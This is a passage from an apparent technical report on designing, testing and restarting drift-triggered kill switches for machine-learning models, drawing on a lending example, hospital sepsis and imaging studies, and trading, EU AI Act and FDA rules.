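| Below 0.30 | None |
| 0.30 to 0.70 | The new model gets at most conditional approval, with closer monitoring |
| 0.70 to 0.90 | Neither conditional approval nor an alarm |
| Above 0.90 | An alarm about the model in use |

Afdideh and colleagues left a gap between 0.70 and 0.90 to keep the system from flipping between two responses near a boundary. But under the decision order in their sepsis experiment, a score of 0.80 gets a milder response than a score of 0.60. A kill switch should instead keep its previous state in such a gap, as the monitor in the pole experiment does between 0.1 and 1.

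The alarm prompts people to investigate but doesn't halt the model. The scheme can also raise an alarm about the old model while rejecting the new one, as it did when the researchers corrupted a batch of 25,000 records. A hospital would then have no acceptable model, so it needs a fallback that doesn't depend on one.

Afdideh and colleagues tested the drift score on real intensive-care records from two hospitals. For each batch size, they drew 100 batches from the original hospital and 100 from the other.

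| Patients in the batch | Average score, other hospital | Batches from the other hospital scoring at least 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.15 | 0% |
| 200 | 0.27 | 11% |
| 500 | 0.40 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.54 | 100% |

No batch from the original hospital reached 0.30, but 100 batches can't rule out a false alarm rate of up to about 3%. The difference between the hospitals was the same in every row, and the score rose only because the significance tests had larger samples. A fixed band therefore corresponds to different amounts of drift at small and large hospitals. No batch from the other hospital reached 0.90, so drift alone would never have triggered the alarm for this change. The study is a retrospective proof of concept that doesn't measure concept shift, and its thresholds are illustrative.

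Its floor for the sepsis model's performance is more useful to a hospital designing a kill switch. The model must catch at least 65% of sepsis cases, roughly the pooled figure for the standard early-warning scores clinicians already use. Those scores are also the natural fallback, so there is little reason to keep running a model that does worse.

In September 2026, Bruce reported in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* that health IT leaders, including Hasan Ahmad of Parkview Health, now design an AI tool's kill switch before launch. A few leaders' accounts don't show how common this is, and such a switch may be a button for staff rather than an automatic trigger. Designing it early still makes sense, because a hospital that has replaced its old screening routine can't bring it back overnight. A halt may also last a long time, because the hospital can't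 simply retrain the model. Afdideh and colleagues note that manufacturers generally lock medical models once a regulator has authorised them, and that later changes require controlled validation.

### Finding the cause

After a halt, the lender must find out whether the pipeline broke, the applicants changed, or the relation between applicants and defaults changed. A wrong diagnosis can be worse than none. Leest and colleagues demonstrated this with their music-streaming model by simulating a fall in listening, a failed join that set half the subscribers' listening to zero, and both together. They then estimated the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, with methods that assume different causes. The table shows each estimate's average error.

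| What really changed | Assuming nothing changed | Assuming the population changed | Assuming a data fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well only when its assumption was right. When both changes happened together, assuming that nothing had changed gave the best estimate of the three.

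Their solution is to reproduce the known changes on old cases with known outcomes. If today's pipeline loses the age field for 60% of applicants, the lender deletes age from 60% of its old applications and fills the gaps exactly as the pipeline does. It then reweights the old applicants to match today's mix, much as WATCH does, using only features that the fault didn't touch. The model's accuracy on these altered cases estimates its accuracy now. Running the test again with one fault repaired shows how much that repair would help.

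On real loan data from LendingClub, with simulated missing fields and failed joins, the estimated accuracy was off by 1.5 percentage points on average, compared with 6.7 points when the researchers assumed no change. The F1 estimates were no better than assuming no change. The researchers also specified which faults were present, whereas a lender would have to identify them first.

A 12-week example with the streaming model and five simulated faults shows how these tests could guide repairs. In week 6, fixing a changed payment code would have helped most, while fixing the join to the customer table would have helped little, even though it was failing for many subscribers. In week 12, refreshing an out-of-date table of listening activity would have lowered the F1 score. The method missed a sharp decline in week 8, when the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled. Leest and colleagues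 did not establish the cause. The method would also miss concept shift, because the old cases carry the old relation between inputs and outcomes.

The lender's quickest test is to compare a sample of recorded incomes with pay slips. If they disagree, the pipeline is at fault. If they agree, either the applicants or their behaviour has changed, and the lender needs outcomes to tell whether the old relation still holds.

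| Cause | What the lender repairs | Evidence needed before a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Broken pipeline | The feed, and any decisions based on bad data | Recorded values match their source |
| Changed population | The model, or the range of applicants it may decide on | Outcomes for the new kind of applicant |
| Changed relation | The model, using recent outcomes | Recent outcomes within the tolerance |

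### When to restart

Engineers have paid less attention to restarting than to stopping. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note that once the fallback takes over in the traditional Simplex design, it stays in control forever. They propose switching back to the original controller and retraining it after its mistakes. This suits a robot, which gets new training data quickly, better than a lender that waits a year for loan outcomes.

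Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reset. An unlatched system returns control as soon as the trigger condition clears, while a latched one waits for a separate release condition, such as a fixed time, a particular state of the machine or a human decision. Auto GCAS releases control once the aircraft is clear of the ground.

If drift left the daily statistic hovering around the halt limit, and above it on half of all days, an unlatched switch would turn the lender's model on or off about 15 times a month. A lower limit for restarting prevents most of this switching. If the restart limit is one standard deviation below the halt limit, and the lender requires five consecutive days below it, the chance that any given five days qualify is about one in 10,000, assuming that days are independent and the statistic is normally distributed.

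Normal inputs are not enough evidence for a restart. In a pure concept shift, the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes while the inputs stay normal, so the lender can't use them to tell whether the model is safe to restart. If the applicants have changed permanently, their inputs will never return to the old range, and a rule that waits for normal inputs will keep the model off forever. The lender could allow an automatic restart after a brief data fault with a known cause, such as a table that arrived late, and require a person's approval for every other restart.

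The evidence for restarting should address the cause of the stop. After the income fault, the lender can check the affected partner's repaired records against pay slips. If 300 records contain no errors, the lender can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of that partner's repaired records are wrong. The partner sends only 50 applications a day, so collecting 300 takes six days. Drawing the 300 from all partners would take less than a day, but only about 15 would come from the affected partner.

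When the population has changed, restarting the model for the new group requires outcome data, which takes longer to collect. In the earlier example of a partner that brings in many farmers, suppose the lender tolerates a default rate of up to 8%. If loan officers approve 240 farmers and 12 default, the rate is 5%, and the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval is about 8%. Collecting these outcomes takes a year. The lender can restart the model for everyone else at once and have the officers decide farmers' applications in the meantime. The model's default rate among farmers could still be higher than 5%, since it might have approved farmers whom the officers refused.

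Some investigations will find no cause because the halt was a false alarm. The restart rule has to allow for this, or staff will invent a cause to get the model running again. The lender could approve a restart when the data checks pass, a sample of records matches its sources and the label-free error estimate looks normal. It should log each such halt as unexplained and look for a pattern if there are several.

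Before putting the model back in use, the lender can run it in the background and compare its scores with the officers' decisions. If the two suddenly disagree about one partner or one type of loan, staff know where to look, though agreement doesn't prove that either is right.

Restarting the model gradually limits the damage if the diagnosis was wrong, but it can leave the officers with more applications than they can handle. If the model takes back only 10% of applications, someone or something else must decide the other 900 a day, and the queue keeps growing unless the older scorecard helps. Without the scorecard, the model has to take at least 700 a day to stop the queue from growing. The lender could begin with small loans from partners unaffected by the fault, then add larger loans, and restore the affected partner last.

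Applicants in the backlog may be riskier than usual, because those with good alternatives will have borrowed elsewhere during the halt. If the lender runs the whole backlog through the model on the first day, it could lower the quality of its loans and trip the drift monitor again. The lender should check these applications as a separate window. For the first few weeks, it could also use a stricter halt limit, since a fault is more likely just after a failed repair than on an ordinary day.

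### Forced halts and simultaneous halts

Anyone who can change enough of a model's inputs can force a halt. A competitor might want to stop the lender's business for a few days, while a fraudster might prefer the fallback because hurried officers or an old scorecard are easier to fool. A more sensitive switch is easier to trigger this way. Halting one source at a time limits how much any single source can shut down, and verifying applicants' identities before counting them makes it harder to flood the system with false applications. The lender also needs to protect the stop command, since anyone who can send it can halt the model without changing its inputs.

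The fallback is part of this defence. If officers and the scorecard can safely handle the work for a week, an attacker gains little by forcing a halt. If the fallback is weak, staff will feel pressure to restart before they understand what happened, and an attacker who causes several false halts may teach them to ignore the next one.

Many companies can also halt together without any attack. If ten lenders each halt on one day in 100 for unrelated reasons, all ten will practically never halt on the same day. But if they rent the same model and buy data from the same credit bureau, one fault can stop them all. Each lender may have assumed that applicants could borrow elsewhere during a halt, but in this case none of the ten can lend to them. The funds of August 2007 faced a similar problem when they all tried to sell at once.

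McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, warns that shutting down widely used AI tools could disrupt work around the world, and advises organisations to plan for it. The lender's plan should assume that its competitors have halted too. The lender can't rely on hiring temporary loan officers from the agency its competitors use, and a backup model from the same vendor may stop too. A vendor that serves many lenders could reduce the damage by quickly telling them which feature or data feed has failed, so that each can halt only the affected applications.

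## Testing the switch before relying on it

The lender has now designed a switch with a threshold, a fallback and a restart rule. Before giving the switch control of the model, the lender should run five tests, starting with those that disrupt the business least.

| Test | What the lender learns |
|---|---|
| Replay a calm period | How often the switch halts a working model |
| Inject faults of known kind and size | Which faults the switch detects, and how late |
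| Replay past incidents | Whether the switch would have tripped before people noticed |
| Run the switch silently | Whether it works on live data |
| Rehearse the stop | How long the system goes on acting after the switch trips |

### Replaying a calm period

The lender picks a past period in which outcomes confirmed that the model was working, feeds that period's applications to the monitor day by day, and counts the halts, all of which are false alarms. The replay must use the data as they originally arrived, including late tables and empty fields. If staff have since repaired the records, the replay will produce fewer halts than live use.

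One year without a false halt is weak evidence that false halts are rare. A switch with an average run length of only 122 days has a 5% chance of running for 365 days without one. To show with 95% confidence that the average run length is at least 1,000 days, the lender would need about 3,000 calm days without a halt, which is more than eight years of data.

Shuffling old applications into new days would create more calm data, but it would also remove the paydays, weekends and slow changes that cause false halts. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) reports that, on two real data streams, thresholds set on shuffled data gave false alarms in 68% to 99% of runs once the data were back in their original order. Correlation between neighbouring cases explained part of this, and the streams also contained real drift. Thresholds set on data in the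 original order removed the false alarms, but the detectors then missed almost all of the injected faults.

A better method is to draw whole weeks at random and join them into artificial years. This keeps the weekday pattern and most of the day-to-day correlation. It loses the seasons and can't produce an event that isn't in the original data, so the resulting run length is probably too optimistic.

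The lender should also set the threshold on one period and count false halts on another. *What Changed?* (2026) does this with simulated streams, tuning each detector until it raises no false alarms and then testing it on separate streams. Two well-known detectors, DDM and EDDM, raised false alarms at every setting tried. A third, Page-Hinkley, stopped raising false alarms only at a threshold where it missed every drift in one benchmark. A false-halt count is therefore of little use without the detection rate at the same threshold.

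### Injecting faults of known size

To measure that rate, the lender copies the data from the calm period, picks a day at random, and alters the applications from that day on. It then counts the days until the switch trips. It repeats the test with other starting days because a fault may be harder to detect around payday than in a quiet week.

In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) tested 14 detectors in this way on seven real datasets, with 50 runs for each dataset and type of drift. They created drift by removing some cases of one class, relabelling a class, rearranging the features, or dropping every case in which one feature was above its median. Each change was either sudden or gradual. A detection counted only if it came before a deadline, and any alarm outside the permitted period counted as false.

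They calculate the average delay from detected drifts only, and warn that it has to be read alongside the share of drifts detected. A switch that catches 10 of 50 faults on the first day and misses the other 40 has a very short average delay. A benchmark may let the detector keep running after an early alarm, but the lender's switch stops the model. If it trips before the injected fault begins, the lender has to count that run as a false halt, with no measurement of delay.

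Most of the 14 detectors tracked the model's errors using immediate access to true labels, which the lender doesn't have. ABCD(X), which uses only the features, was the closest to an input monitor. On a score that combines misses and false alarms, it ranked first on every dataset when the features were suddenly rearranged. Its average rank was 13.1 when a class was relabelled, as expected, but it was also 12.7 when half of one feature's range disappeared, which is a large change in the inputs. Success on one kind of input drift is therefore poor evidence of success on another. Most detectors also had more difficulty with gradual drift than with sudden drift.

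The benchmark shuffles each dataset before injecting the drift, so that unknown drifts don't confuse the results. Cerqueira and colleagues acknowledge that this removes the data's temporal structure. The lender should inject its faults into data in the original order, and cover at least the cases below.

| Injected fault | Expected result |
|---|---|
| One partner sends monthly incomes | Halt the same evening |
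| A join gives each applicant a stranger's income | The joint test trips, although each column looks normal |
| The average loan request rises by 1% a week | Halt in about week 5, with a fixed reference and a 5% limit |
| Students rise from 5% to 60% of applicants | Alert, then a halt only if the error estimate also signals harm |
| Salaried customers default twice as often, with unchanged inputs | No response from any input monitor |

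The last row is a check on the test itself. If the input monitors trip more often than they did in the calm replay, the altered file probably contains an unintended difference, such as a different date format.

The lender should repeat each fault at several sizes to find the smallest one the switch reliably detects. If the switch catches all 50 copies of a fault, the lender can be 95% confident that it catches at least 94% of faults of that kind and size, but the result doesn't extend to other faults. The lender should also keep cases where drift hardly affects the model's performance in the results, because real data include them. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026), which compares ten detectors on 16 datasets, keeps such streams for the same reason.

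### Replaying the sepsis alerts of 2020

People can inject only the faults they think of, so the lender should also replay real incidents. The best-documented one involves the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used program that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. In April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalization, the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses had reported getting too many.

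*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted at most one alert per patient per day at Michigan and three other health systems. It lined up the hospitals by the date of the first COVID-19 case.

| Days since the first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight weeks before | 10,194 | 921 | 9.0% |
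| 0–6 | 9,830 | 921 | 9.4% |
| 7–13 | 8,593 | 911 | 10.6% |
| 14–20 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15.2% |
| 21–27 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 20.5% |
| 28–34 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 22.8% |
| 35–41 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23.0% |

Suppose a switch trips when a weekly figure is more than three standard deviations from its average over the eight earlier weeks. For the share of patients with an alert, the standard deviation is 0.43 percentage points, so the limit is 10.3%. The switch would have tripped at the end of day 13, one to two weeks before Michigan's pause.

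The same rule applied to the number of alerts has a limit of 1,047 a day. The week of days 14–20 falls just below that limit, at 1,042, so the switch trips only at the end of day 27, about when the nurses' complaints led to the pause. The alert count rose late because the hospitals were emptying. The same statistical rule applied to the number of patients in the same data has a lower limit of 9,854 and trips at the end of day 6, three weeks earlier.

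These dates are rough because eight weeks are too few to estimate a standard deviation reliably. The share's true standard deviation could plausibly be twice the estimate, in which case the limit would be 11.6% and the switch would trip a week later. Eight weeks are also far too few to show how often the rule would trip in an ordinary year. A single small hospital has much noisier data than 24 hospitals combined. With 100 patients, chance alone moves the daily share by about 2.9 points, so a three-standard-deviation limit for a daily check would be near 18%.

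The replay also can't show whether a halt would have been right, because Wong and colleagues measured the share of patients with an alert, not the model's accuracy. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and many of the extra alerts may have been correct. But even correct alerts can overload nurses, who received 43% more alerts for 35% fewer patients in the third week after the first COVID-19 case than in the third week before it. Many hospitals had also designed their response to these alerts for bacterial sepsis, and that response may not suit patients with COVID-19.

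### Seven hospitals in Toronto

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, used records from a much longer period, covering 143,049 patients admitted to general wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. They trained a model on records up to 2018 to predict whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks, then simulated its use in 2019 and 2020.

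The drift detector needs no outcomes from the patients it monitors. It passes each record through a classifier and uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to compare the resulting probabilities with those of earlier patients. This combination was chosen by injecting noise into the records and swapping features, then tested on changes that had really happened. In the simulated deployment, the detector ran every day on patients from the latest 14 days.

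Subasri and colleagues found no shift when they compared the pandemic period as a whole with earlier records. With a 14-day window, they found one in April 2020, during the first wave of COVID-19 and Ontario's first lockdown. A replay with long windows can therefore miss an incident that the live switch would catch with shorter ones.

In 2015 two of the hospitals replaced their test for troponin, a protein that signals heart damage, with a more sensitive version. The detector found no shift, though staff might have expected the new test to affect the model. The detector did respond when one hospital changed how often it ordered two other blood tests. Those shifts reduced the model's performance in several groups of patients. For people with respiratory disease, the AUROC fell by 0.12. (AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a patient who dies than to one who survives, so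 guessing scores 0.5.) A list of incidents for replay should include both changes that did damage and changes that people only feared would do so.

Subasri and colleagues then let the detector trigger retraining on recent patients. This worked better than retraining at fixed intervals or leaving the model unchanged. An improvement is believable, but not one as large as they report. They give an AUROC gain of 0.44 over the unchanged model during the pandemic, which would mean the unchanged model was hardly better than guessing. But elsewhere in the paper they report that the model had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.87 for five large groups of diagnoses.

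Drift-triggered retraining also depends on a low rate of false alarms. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) simulated 500 data streams of each of four types, and frequent false alarms made the models worse in nearly every case. For a kill switch, the Toronto study is evidence only about detection, because a model kept making predictions throughout the simulation.

### How many images a detector needs

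*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested drift detectors on 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system near Toronto. The best detector combined an embedding of each image with the outputs of a model that looks for 14 conditions. It detected the arrival of COVID-19 after a delay, and it also detected the end of the first wave. Because it compared new images with a reference set that moved forward in time, it could also flag a return to normal as drift.

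The model's average AUROC stayed stable throughout, so a switch triggered by this detector would have halted a model whose measured performance had not fallen. However, software had extracted the true labels from radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues point out that drift can corrupt labels made this way. An average over 14 conditions can also hide a decline in one of them.

A separate experiment added male patients to the sample. With 4,000 images, the detector found the change once the added men made up 40% of the sample, but with 500 images it missed the change even at 50%. The dataset contains about 4,000 usable images for each month, so a large three-site hospital system would need a month of X-rays for one check of that sensitivity. Sensitivity also varied by age. The detector detected the change when an extra 5% of the sample came from patients aged 18 to 35, but for patients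 over 65 it took an extra 30%.

In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) simulated shifts in 130,486 photographs of the retina, which doctors use to screen for diabetic eye disease. Their most successful method was a classifier trained to tell new photographs from old ones. The table shows how many photographs it needed from each group, for training and testing combined.

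| All the new photographs are | Photographs needed | Share of shifts detected |
|---|---|---|
| Too poor to interpret | 150 | 100% |
| Of the lowest acceptable quality | 1,000 | 100% |
| Of patients with other conditions, such as glaucoma | 1,000 | 100% |
| Of Latin American patients, already the majority | 2,500 | nearly 100% |
| Of women | 30,500 | 79% |

A clinic that takes 50 photographs a day would collect 1,000 in 20 days and 30,500 in about 20 months. Failing to detect a change to only female patients would do little harm in this case, because the model found 66% of referable cases among both women and men. The harm is harder to judge for patients with other conditions. The model found 82% of referable cases among them, compared with 58% among everyone else, but its overall accuracy was lower for them.

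These shifts were extreme because every new photograph came from the subgroup. When Koch and colleagues weakened a shift in image quality, detection rates fell. They recommend testing the method on shifts seen in real deployments before using it for live monitoring.

### Running the switch without power

Stored data rarely reproduce everything that goes wrong in live use. A table may arrive ten minutes after the daily check, or two servers may end the day at different times. In silent running, the monitor reads live applications and records when it would have halted the model, but its decisions do not affect the gate.

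Hospitals often test models this way. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* defines silent deployment as running a tool in the background and logging outputs that nobody sees or uses for care. The lender keeps the model in use and runs only the switch silently. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* lists data availability, timing, calibration and the number of alerts among the things a silent phase can test.

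Silent running also lets the lender see, a year later, whether the loans the model approved after a trip were worse than usual. Once the switch can halt the model, the lender loses this evidence because the halt prevents those loans. During silent running, someone still has to read the log every day and stop the model by hand if a trip looks serious.

Three months without a false halt aren't enough to confirm the false-halt rate. If a switch averages one false halt every 100 days, when the lender wants one every 1,000, it still has a 41% chance of producing none in 90 days. The test period should be long enough to include a month end, a holiday and at least one software release.

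*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published between 2015 and 2025 but no formal guidelines for running them, a gap that Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes as concerning. Nearly all the trials reported technical measures of performance, but far fewer checked the outputs against what clinicians established about the patient. *The silent trial* advises choosing a clinic with enough patients to collect the data in a reasonable time. One English chest X-ray project, described in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, used the results of its silent phase to choose settings and prepare a formal safety case.

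Monitoring software needs the same kind of trial. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) describes installing a platform at two UK National Health Service trusts to monitor two commercial X-ray programs. The platform processed 898 old X-rays at one site and 564 at the other, and results reached its dashboard after 20 seconds on average.

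It flagged 78 of the 898 images as unusual, mostly because of poor positioning, implants or other visible problems. But the researchers had used the same images to set the limit, choosing a level that roughly a tenth would exceed, so the number flagged is not evidence of drift. CUSUM charts signalled a change in four of the findings that the programs report. The researchers did not correct for running many charts at once, and say some signals may be due to chance.

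The lender can learn most from the team's loss of the input and output analyses for the second site. The platform kept raw monitoring data for 30 days, and the team extracted that site's data too late. A lender that waits five weeks to investigate a halt could lose its evidence in the same way. Luis and colleagues did not test any corrective action.

Most of this evidence comes from simulations. The Toronto study simulated deployment on old records, Kore and colleagues combined old X-rays with artificial shifts, Koch and colleagues created all their shifts, and FAMOS ran on old images. Michigan stopped a live system, but people made that decision. For *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues screened 628 records on the evaluation of medical AI after development and included only 18 studies, few of which monitored a system in live use. They found that comparable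 trials of monitoring systems and of the responses to their warnings were largely absent. None of the studies described here let a drift statistic halt a live model, so the lender has to produce that evidence itself.

### Rehearsing the stop

Wong and colleagues say health systems are responsible for being able to assess and disable AI alerts quickly. The only way to know that a stop works is to use it and measure the time from when the drift statistic passes the threshold to the last action based on the model's output. A rehearsal at the lender might produce a record of this timing.

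| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| The daily check starts | 18:00 |
| The drift statistic passes the threshold | 18:12 |
| The gate blocks new scores | 18:13 |
| The email system sends the last approval | 18:40 |
| The bank pays the last loan | 06:00 the next day |

In the rehearsal, the gate closed within a minute, but the system kept paying out loans for 11 hours and 48 minutes. The lender meant to release them only after the daily check had passed, but the payment software had loaded the day's approvals at 17:00 and did not check the gate again. A replay would not have found this fault, because it ends when the drift statistic crosses its threshold. The fix is to have the payment software check the gate before each payment, and then to repeat the rehearsal.

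The rehearsal should start with the inputs, because pressing the stop button tests the gate but not the monitor or the connection between them. The lender can send a batch of corrupted test applications through the live system, marked so that no real money moves, and wait for the switch to trip. It should do this on a Friday evening without warning the engineer on call. A separate rehearsal should crash the monitor and check that its permit expires and applications go to the fallback.

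Staff need to rehearse a halt too. The estimate that loan officers can handle 300 applications a day is untested until they have done it with the older scorecard running and real applicants waiting. To keep the queue short, the lender could rehearse on a Sunday, when only 500 applications arrive, provided it brings in the weekday staff. More frequent rehearsals can halt the model for just one partner, with 50 applications a day. Each rehearsal should end with a restart under the written rule, approved by the person who would approve it in a real halt.

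### What the acceptance report contains

The lender should collect the results in a short report before it lets the switch halt the model. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends much of the same content for hospital laboratories, including separate warning and stop thresholds, suspension when safety is threatened, approval by a named person, an audit trail and a plan for restoring an earlier version. The entries below are invented.

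| Part of the report | The lender's entry |
|---|---|
| What the lender tested | Versions of the model, pipeline, reference data and monitor |
| Threshold | Its value, the data used to set it, and the costs assumed |
| False halts | None in 365 calm days, so the run length is probably above 122 days |
| Injected faults | Share detected and delay for each kind and size, with misses included |
| Known blind spots | Concept shift with unchanged inputs, and faults affecting fewer than 20 applications a day |
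| Past incidents | For each one, when the switch would have tripped and when staff noticed |
| Silent running | 90 days with two trips, both caused by a late table |
| Rehearsed stop | 14 minutes from breach to last action, after repairs to the payment software |
| Fallback | 300 applications a day, enough for a full halt of about two days |
| Restart | The evidence required and the person who approves it |
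| Records | Inputs and logs kept for two years |

The false-halt entry is deliberately modest because the lender had only one year of data. Claiming a run length of 1,000 days without qualification would hide that limit.

Someone other than the switch's developers should run the tests, and the risk committee that chose the threshold should decide whether the results are good enough. The committee may accept the switch for some uses only. For example, it could let the switch halt one partner at a time but still require a person's approval for a full halt. The report should also state when the acceptance lapses. A retrained model, a new feature or a different payment system can each invalidate part of the acceptance, and the lender then has to repeat the affected tests.

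## What regulators ask of a stop mechanism

None of the main rules on trading, medical devices or AI in general requires a company to halt a model because its inputs have drifted. Regulators ask that someone monitor the system and be able to stop it, and they mostly let people decide when monitoring should lead to a stop. They require few automatic stops, and those respond to what a system does, such as sending an order that is too large.

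### Trading algorithms

Trading has the most detailed rules. MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, requires firms that trade by algorithm to have effective risk controls. A 2017 regulation known as RTS 6 sets out the details. Article 12 of RTS 6 requires firms to be able to "cancel immediately, as an emergency measure, any or all of its unexecuted orders". The regulation calls this "kill functionality", but Article 12 doesn't list the conditions for using it.

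Article 15 requires automatic limits. The firm must block orders that are too large or too far from the market price. It must also count how often a strategy has been applied, and after a preset number of repetitions the system "shall be automatically disabled until re-enabled by a designated staff member". This is close to a drift-triggered kill switch because it has a threshold, an automatic halt and a restart rule. However, the firm counts the system's actions instead of measuring its inputs. A model trained in calm markets could therefore lose money throughout a crisis without reaching any of these limits.

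For everything else, RTS 6 relies on staff, who monitor trading in real time under Article 16 using a system that must generate alerts within five seconds of an event.

The US equivalent is Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010 for brokers with direct access to a market. Their controls must "prevent the entry of erroneous orders" by rejecting those that exceed price or size limits or look like duplicates. They must also block orders that would take a customer or the broker past a credit or capital limit. The rule doesn't use the term "kill switch".

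The SEC's first case under the rule shows why regulators put the limits on orders. In August 2012, outdated code at the broker Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and the firm lost over $460 million. The customers' orders were ordinary, so an input monitor would probably have found nothing wrong. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight did not design these emails as alerts and nobody acted on them. The firm paid a $12 million penalty in 2013.

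MiFID II and RTS 6 don't address AI specifically. On 26 February 2026, the EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA (2026), published a non-binding briefing on algorithmic trading for national supervisors, with a section on AI. According to a summary by the law firm CMS, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, the regulator expects firms to cover AI in their annual self-assessments, use explainable algorithms, and ensure that compliance staff have at least a general understanding of how the systems work.

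According to the briefing, a firm that uses someone else's algorithm must be able to suspend it without the provider's consent. Firms must also retest an algorithm after any modification that may alter its behaviour. Drift can make an algorithm's results worse without anyone modifying it, so drift alone wouldn't trigger this retest.

CMS adds that firms should base their order limits on quantitative data, revise them periodically and keep statistics on how often the limits are triggered. A firm with a drift switch would need the same records to estimate its rate of false halts.

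### The EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness but, as CMS notes, not trading systems. If the invented lender operated in the EU, its model would therefore be high-risk.

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or puts its name on it, from the deployer, which uses it. A lender that builds its own model is both. The table lists the provisions closest to a kill switch.

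| Provision | Who must act | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14, human oversight | Provider | People can interrupt the system through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that leaves it in a safe state |
| Article 15, robustness | Provider | The system is as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which may involve "backup or fail-safe plans" |
| Article 26(4), input data | Deployer | Input data under its control are "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose |
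| Article 26(5), monitoring | Deployer | It monitors the system and must "suspend the use of that system" if it has reason to think the system may present a risk |
| Article 72, post-market monitoring | Provider | It collects and analyses performance data throughout the system's lifetime |

Article 14 is about a person's ability to stop the system. An automatic switch could send the same stop command, but the lender would still need a manual control.

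Article 26(4) comes closest to addressing input drift. A lender that feeds monthly incomes into a field for annual ones would have trouble arguing that its inputs were relevant. But the article concerns how inputs relate to the system's purpose, whereas a drift monitor compares them with the training data. If the model's purpose is to assess loans to the general public, applications from farmers are representative of that purpose even if the validation data included only 20 farmers. The article also doesn't specify a statistic or threshold, or require a halt.

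Article 26(5) requires deployers to halt a system when they judge that it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and to inform the provider or distributor and the authorities "without undue delay". A drift alarm can inform that judgement. If the lender's monitor trips and its staff find that the model is wrongly refusing one partner's customers but leave the model running, the log would be evidence against the lender in an investigation.

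A provider could link halting to drift much more strongly by writing a drift limit into a high-risk system's instructions and telling deployers to stop using the model when the limit is passed. Deployers have to use and monitor the system according to those instructions. Banks have a partial exception, because they can meet the monitoring duty by following the EU's existing rules on their internal governance.

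The record-keeping minimum is less helpful. Deployers generally have to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but the lender waits a year to find out whether a loan was good. If it deleted its logs after six months, it could not compare its drift alarms with the defaults that followed.

These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

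### Voluntary guidance and medical devices in the US

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework recommends that organisations have mechanisms and assigned responsibilities to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate AI systems" whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use (Manage 2.4). As in the AI Act, the reason for stopping a system is its behaviour.

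Another NIST outcome, Measure 2.6, comes closer to the idea of a training regime. Under it, organisations should show that a system can "fail safely, particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits". A drift-triggered halt would be one way to do this. NIST leaves the method to the organisation, which could also have the system refuse unfamiliar inputs one at a time.

The FDA expects manufacturers to monitor their medical devices but hasn't set a drift level at which a device must stop. Dolin and colleagues cite FDA guidelines on medical software that emphasise prospective, statistically valid monitoring of performance in real use. The agency's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that manufacturers describe how they will detect changes in performance and monitor possible causes, including changes in the input data. Even final FDA guidance only makes recommendations.

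In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in use. Its questions included what triggers a closer evaluation and how organisations respond when performance declines, which suggests that the agency had not yet chosen a trigger.

The FDA has done more to make retraining easier. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to a model and how the manufacturer will test them. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This helps when a model has to be replaced because of drift, but a hospital still has to decide whether to use the old model until the new one is ready.

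If the agency finds a reasonable probability that a device would cause "serious, adverse health consequences or death", it can order the manufacturer to stop distributing the device and to tell hospitals to stop using it. Someone must first connect the device with the danger, which is difficult when the device fails silently.

Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which 9% of registered AI tools had a surveillance plan, which suggests that few manufacturers have planned even the monitoring. The figure could miss manufacturers that monitor without a formal plan, and it could include plans that nobody carries out. The share of tools that a drift statistic can stop automatically is probably far lower than 9%, because surveillance usually means collecting reports and reviewing results.

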